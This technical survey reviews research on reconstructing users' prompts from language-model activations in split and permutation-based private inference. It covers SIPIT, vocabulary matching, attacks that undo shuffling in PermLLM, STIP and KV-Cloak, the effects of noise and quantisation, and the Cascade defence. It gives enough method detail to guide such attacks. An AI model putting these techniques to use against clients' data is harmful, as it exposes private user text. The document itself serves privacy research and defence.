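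On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long. Ten of the prompts were random token sequences, which no language model could have predicted. SIPIT took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tested tokens in random order. An older gradient method for finding prompts recovered none of them in 6,133 seconds. SIPIT's running time rose only slightly between the first layer and the last, so running more layers on the client does little to slow the attack.

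SIPIT also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. It tested about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position, or roughly 270 tokens for Llama, and took nine minutes per Llama prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues present this as a test of robustness to noise. But if the attacker's copy of the model had the same rounded weights, as their description suggests, the attacker's candidate activations contained the same rounding errors and there was little noise to overcome.

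Thomas and colleagues use a language model to order the candidates. In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), the preprint that preceded *Hidden No More*, they report that the ordering cut the average number of trials per token to about 100, more than a thousand times fewer than an unordered search needs. Recovering a 50-token prompt took about two minutes.

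The attack can't require an exact match, because computers round after each addition and the order of additions on a graphics processor varies. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. The attack therefore accepts the first token whose state is within a threshold of the observed one, measured by the sum of absolute differences. If no token passes, it takes the closest. Each layer has its own threshold, set using 50 example prompts.

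The attack was tested on 1,000 new prompts at six depths. It recovered every prompt exactly from Gemma-2-2B, and between 99.7% and 100% of them from Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the errors came from the shortcut, in prompts with an odd line break or an accidental repetition such as "the price price was high". In these cases the language model ranked a wrong token above the right one, and the wrong token happened to pass the threshold. Testing the whole vocabulary would avoid these errors.

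Nikolaou and colleagues write that Thomas and colleagues' attack has to score every token before choosing one. The published algorithm for that attack stops early, so it differs less from SIPIT than this description suggests. SIPIT has a proof that the matching token is unique, while Thomas and colleagues assumed uniqueness and found that it held.

### Which tokens a slower search misses

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied how such a search fails. They attacked the last layer of GPT-2 Small, also one position at a time, but rounded only once per position. Their method adjusts a vector for up to *K* steps, lists the *C* nearest tokens and tests them in order of distance. It keeps the first token that reproduces the observed state, or the nearest one if none does. The table shows how often the method exactly recovered ten-token prompts taken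 from web pages.

| Setting | Steps (K) | Candidates (C) | Prompts tested | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | 100 | 35.0% |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% |

They attribute the rise from 66.9% to 97.5% to the longer candidate list. But the high-accuracy setting also doubled the number of steps. In a separate experiment, 2,000 steps with only 2,000 candidates gave about 84%, so the extra steps may account for roughly half of the improvement. If the list included all 50,257 tokens, the method would be an exhaustive search.

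Tested on 100 of these prompts, SIPIT recovered them all at 0.65 seconds per token, while the high-accuracy setting recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token. SIPIT tests a token at every step, so it can stop as soon as it reaches the right one. The slower method often gets close to the right token early and then spends hundreds more steps refining its vector.

The errors were mostly common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. GPT-2's vectors for these tokens are nearly parallel, so a small error in the search leads to the wrong token. Names, technical terms and digits have more distinctive vectors, and Słowikowski and Majewski report that their method recovered these tokens almost perfectly. Qu and colleagues' attack, which used a language model, instead got a flight number and a date wrong. If the GPT-2 result holds for larger models, an attacker who tests tokens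 directly would recover a password more easily than the words around it.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Of 542 wrong tokens, 417 began with a space, but so do most tokens in ordinary English text. The errors came from only about 150 prompts, an average of three to four each. Many of them probably followed from an earlier mistake, since a wrong token changes all the states that the method computes after it. Counting only the first mistake in each prompt and comparing error rates by type of word would settle the question.

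The most useful finding for an attacker is that wrong tokens can be detected. When every token was right, the total squared error between the recomputed and observed states was about 10⁻¹¹. After a wrong token, the error jumped, and by the end of the prompt it was about ten orders of magnitude larger. Because the map from prompts to states is injective, a text whose states match at every position must be the right text. Image attackers have no such check. In the two-pixel example, several images matched the activations perfectly, and a diffusion attack can invent a face without any sign that it is wrong.

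### Distinct states can still be close

Injectivity rules out exact ties, but not near ones. In the model with one weight, θ = 1.999 gives the states 3.998 and 3.996, which both round to 4.00 at two decimal places. An attack can tolerate more noise or rounding when the candidates' states are farther apart.

Suppose two candidate tokens produce states that are a distance of 2 apart, and the client adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every number in the state. The attacker chooses the candidate nearer to the noisy state. Only the noise along the line between the two candidates matters, and the attacker is wrong if that noise moves the state more than 1, half the distance, towards the other candidate. A shift that large is two standard deviations and happens about 2.3% of the time. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the same shift would be ten standard deviations and would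 happen about once in 10²³ attempts.

At an error rate of 2.3% per token, only 63% of 20-token texts would be recovered without a mistake, and a mistake distorts the comparisons for every later token. Errors are more frequent when a token has more than one close rival. But the attacker can keep several possible texts and drop those that stop fitting.

A language model would make some tokens easier to recover and others harder. If it assigns the true token 100 times the probability of the rival, the best rule for combining the two kinds of evidence reduces the error from 2.3% to about 0.1%. If it assigns the rival 100 times the probability of the true token, as is typical for unusual names, the error rises to about 20%.

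Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT succeeds if the length of the error vector at each position is less than half the distance between the closest candidates. This condition is much stricter than necessary for random noise, because it must also cover an error that points straight at the wrong candidate, whereas random noise spreads over all of the state's directions. GPT-2 Small's states have 768 numbers, so noise of 0.1 in each gives an error of length about 0.1 × √768 = 2.8. That is more than half the distance of 2 in the example, so the theorem no longer guarantees success, although the attacker would almost never be wrong.

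The closest two prompts are 0.001 apart in Llama-3.1-8B's first layer and 0.62 apart in its last. In the first layer, noise of 0.001 would cause one to be mistaken for the other 31% of the time. In the last layer, noise of 0.1 would do so only about 0.1% of the time. The small distance in the first layer probably comes from prompts that end in the same token, because a single layer has mixed in little of the earlier text. Vocabulary matching compares different tokens after the same text, and their activations should be further apart.

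Raw distances can also be misleading. von Strauss found that they grow with depth mainly because the states get longer, and that they stay roughly stable after adjusting for length. Nikolaou and colleagues found that rounding the weights of three models to 8 or 4 bits raised the smallest distance by 1.5 to 5 times. They conclude that quantisation preserves the separation between prompts, but they report no distances adjusted for length, so the same caution applies.

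Rounding the activations is a more direct test for split inference, since a client might round them to save bandwidth. Von Strauss rounded activations from Llama 3 and Qwen models to 8 bits and found no collisions among the sampled prompts. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in deeper layers.

A rough calculation shows why collisions start so late. Suppose the client rounds 768 numbers to the nearest whole number, and the difference between two states is spread evenly over them. If the states are 2 apart, each number differs by about 0.07, so about 7% of the numbers, or around 55, still differ after rounding. The expected count falls below one only when the states are about 0.03 apart, and at that distance about 44% of pairs of states become identical.

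von Strauss also measured how far the last state moves per changed token, and found that for the most similar prompts this shrinks as texts get longer. Nikolaou and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small the smallest distance grows at short lengths and then levels off. The two results are compatible, because longer prompts can differ in more places, and dividing the same distance by more changed tokens gives a smaller number. Neither measures the distance between candidates for a single token, which is what limits vocabulary matching.

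The argument from finite counts also applies to images, whose pixels usually have 256 possible values. The two-pixel network adds its inputs with equal weights, so (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) give the same sum. With two random weights near 1, all 65,536 pairs of pixel values would almost surely give different sums, but the average gap between neighbouring sums would be less than a hundredth of one brightness step. A little noise would make most of the sums indistinguishable. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem, and even if such a model were injective, an attacker would still not have a small set of candidates to test.

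### When the attacker's copy differs

Fine-tuning that the attacker doesn't know about shifts the client's states away from the attacker's candidates. By the same half-distance rule, the matches stay correct if the shift is small enough. A larger shift can make every match wrong, although an attacker might estimate and subtract any part of it that is the same for all tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues and Słowikowski and Majewski gave the attacker the exact weights, so their results of 100% and 97.5% apply to a client running a published model unchanged. The evidence on altered weights comes from other attacks and is mixed. Qu and colleagues' attack still worked well after LoRA fine-tuning, while Dong and colleagues' white-box search did badly with approximate weights.

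Attacks on split models during training also fall short of perfect recovery. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) tested a model with six public layers on the client. An attack on the activations alone recovered 94.2% of the tokens but only 13.7% of documents exactly. Adding the gradients that the server returns raised these figures to 97.4% and 37.8%. Exact recovery ranged from 1.7% to 58.6% with the same split point and no defence, depending on what the attacker observed, what it knew and the resources it used. A low figure from one attack is therefore weak evidence about what the activations contain.

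The same tests covered a defence called secret mixup, in which the client blends each activation with a private decoy from an earlier batch. Secret mixup cut exact recovery to at most 1.5% of documents, but the attacks still recovered 83% to 91% of the tokens, and a reader can usually follow a document with one word in ten missing.

### Shuffled hidden states

Some systems let a server work on hidden states in a scrambled order. They aim to avoid secure multi-party computation, where several parties compute on encrypted shares, because it is thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. *PermLLM* (2024) argues that its method is safe because, with 32 or more attention heads, the attention scores have more than 2¹¹⁷ possible orderings. Like Gupta and Raskar's counting argument for split learning, this applies only to an attacker who tries the orderings one by one.

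Thomas and colleagues adapted vocabulary matching to three kinds of shuffling:

- If the client shuffles the tokens, exactly one state depends on a single token. The attacker compares every one-token candidate with all the states, and the match reveals both the first token and its place in the shuffled list. They remove that state and look for the one that depends on two tokens, and so on. Ten tokens have 3.6 million possible orders, but the attacker needs no extra runs of the model, only more comparisons.
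- If the client shuffles the numbers within each state, the attacker sorts both the observed state and the candidate from smallest to largest. The states (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) both become (1, 2, 3), so all the possible orderings reduce to one.
- If the client does both, the attacker combines the two methods.

At every depth tested, the combined version recovered at least 99.0% of prompts exactly from Gemma-2-2B and at least 97.6% from Llama-3.1-8B. Shuffled activations are harder to put back in order when they come from a vision transformer, because the attacker has to infer each patch's position from traces of its position embedding. In a causal language model, each state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, and this dependence reveals the order.

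Thomas and colleagues apply the attack to PermLLM and to two similar systems, STIP and Centaur. The case against PermLLM is the weakest, because its designers send the shuffled values to the user, who already knows the prompt, and not to the model provider. In STIP, a separate server sees shuffled states. The server doesn't have the embedding matrix, which the attack needs, but many models reuse that matrix in their last layer, and the server holds a shuffled copy of that layer. The server could also collect token vectors from many users' requests.

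STIP and Centaur also argue that reconstruction would be hard by citing a theorem about distance correlation, the measure that NoPeek uses. The theorem states that a shuffled vector has, on average, a lower distance correlation with the input than a random projection of the input onto a single number. But one exact number can be enough to identify a token, because a 32-bit number has about 4 billion possible values and GPT-2 has only 50,257 tokens. Thomas and colleagues also prove that one pair of variables can have a lower distance correlation than another and still be easier to reconstruct.

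### Noise and shuffling together

They then tried changing the states of Gemma-2-2B as well as shuffling them. They added Gaussian noise to the input vectors, placed a random vector before the text, and rounded the model's weights. The table gives the attack's ROUGE-L score, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order and is 1 for identical texts. The figures come from whichever of six layers was easiest to attack. The last column shows the model's score on LiveBench, a broad test of language, reasoning and mathematics, relative to the unchanged model's.

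| Change | Not shuffled | Tokens shuffled | Numbers shuffled | Both | Model quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise, 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Noise, 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random vector first | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| 8-bit weights | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| 4-bit weights | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

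Without shuffling, none of the changes protected the text. Even noise of 0.1, which ruined the model, left the attack with a score of 0.91. Noise of 0.01 with shuffling hid the text without measurably reducing the model's quality. The quality scores were slightly above 100%, which is within the benchmark's normal variation.

Sorting probably explains part of this. It discards which number came from which neuron, and the sorted lists must be more alike from token to token than the states themselves. The candidates are then closer together, so a little noise is enough to cause a wrong match. When the client shuffles only the tokens, a likely cause is that one wrong match removes the wrong state from the list and spoils the rest of the search.

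The attack in these tests keeps only one guess at each step. An attacker could instead keep several, or average repeated requests if the client adds fresh noise each time. Thomas and colleagues warn that resisting their attack is necessary for security but not sufficient. They also haven't attacked a shuffle that can move any number to any position across the whole set of states.

*When Shuffling Fails* (2026) breaks another shuffling scheme, KV-Cloak, which scrambles a language model's key-value cache. The cache stores vectors for earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. The attack submits a prompt that repeats one token, which makes the cache entries nearly identical, so shuffling them has little visible effect. This reduces the *b*! possible orderings of a block of *b* entries to as few as *b* distinguishable cases. For 16 entries, that would be 16 cases instead of about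 2 × 10¹³.

After a single such prompt, the attacker can undo the scrambling well enough to recover every token, but not their order, across eleven models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The reconstructed texts had an average similarity in meaning of 0.947 to the originals, and the attack identified sensitive values correctly 97.5% of the time. Unlike vocabulary matching, the attack requires the attacker to submit their own prompt.

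### Dividing the tokens among several parties

*Hidden No More* proposes a defence that withholds states from the attacker, and Thomas and colleagues' *Cascade* (2025) describes how it works. Most operations in a transformer treat each token separately, and only attention combines information across tokens. One group of computers therefore runs the separate operations, with each computer handling a subset of the token positions. A second group computes attention between subsets and returns partial results, which the first group adds together. The model's answers don't change, because the computers carry out almost the same calculation as an undivided model.

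A party that sees only some positions has to guess the tokens in between. Suppose it holds the states at positions 3, 5 and 10. The third state depends on three unknown tokens, so with a vocabulary of size *V* the party needs up to V³ trials to match it. The fifth state then takes up to V² trials and the tenth up to V⁵. Gemma-2-2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so V⁵ is about 10²⁷. The number of trials therefore depends mainly on the largest gap between visible positions, and Thomas and colleagues expect a gap of three to be out of reach for any realistic attacker. The party can't match tokens after its last visible position, though it may guess some of them from context.

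This count treats every token as equally likely, but the same group had shown that a language model reduces the search to an average of about 100 candidates per token. If that held for unseen positions, a gap of three tokens would take about 100³, or a million, trials instead of 10¹⁶. At the speed of the group's own attack, roughly 40 trials a second, that is about seven hours. The estimate is optimistic for the attacker, who would have to guess three tokens in a row with no confirmation until the third, and rare tokens need far more than 100 candidates. Even so, predictable phrases would be much less protected than the formula suggests, while names and numbers would keep most of their protection.

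Thomas and colleagues report that Cascade also resisted trained inverse networks. It runs up to 100 times as fast as secure multi-party computation and sends less than a 150th as much data, but it offers no cryptographic guarantee and fails if enough of the parties pool their states to close the gaps.
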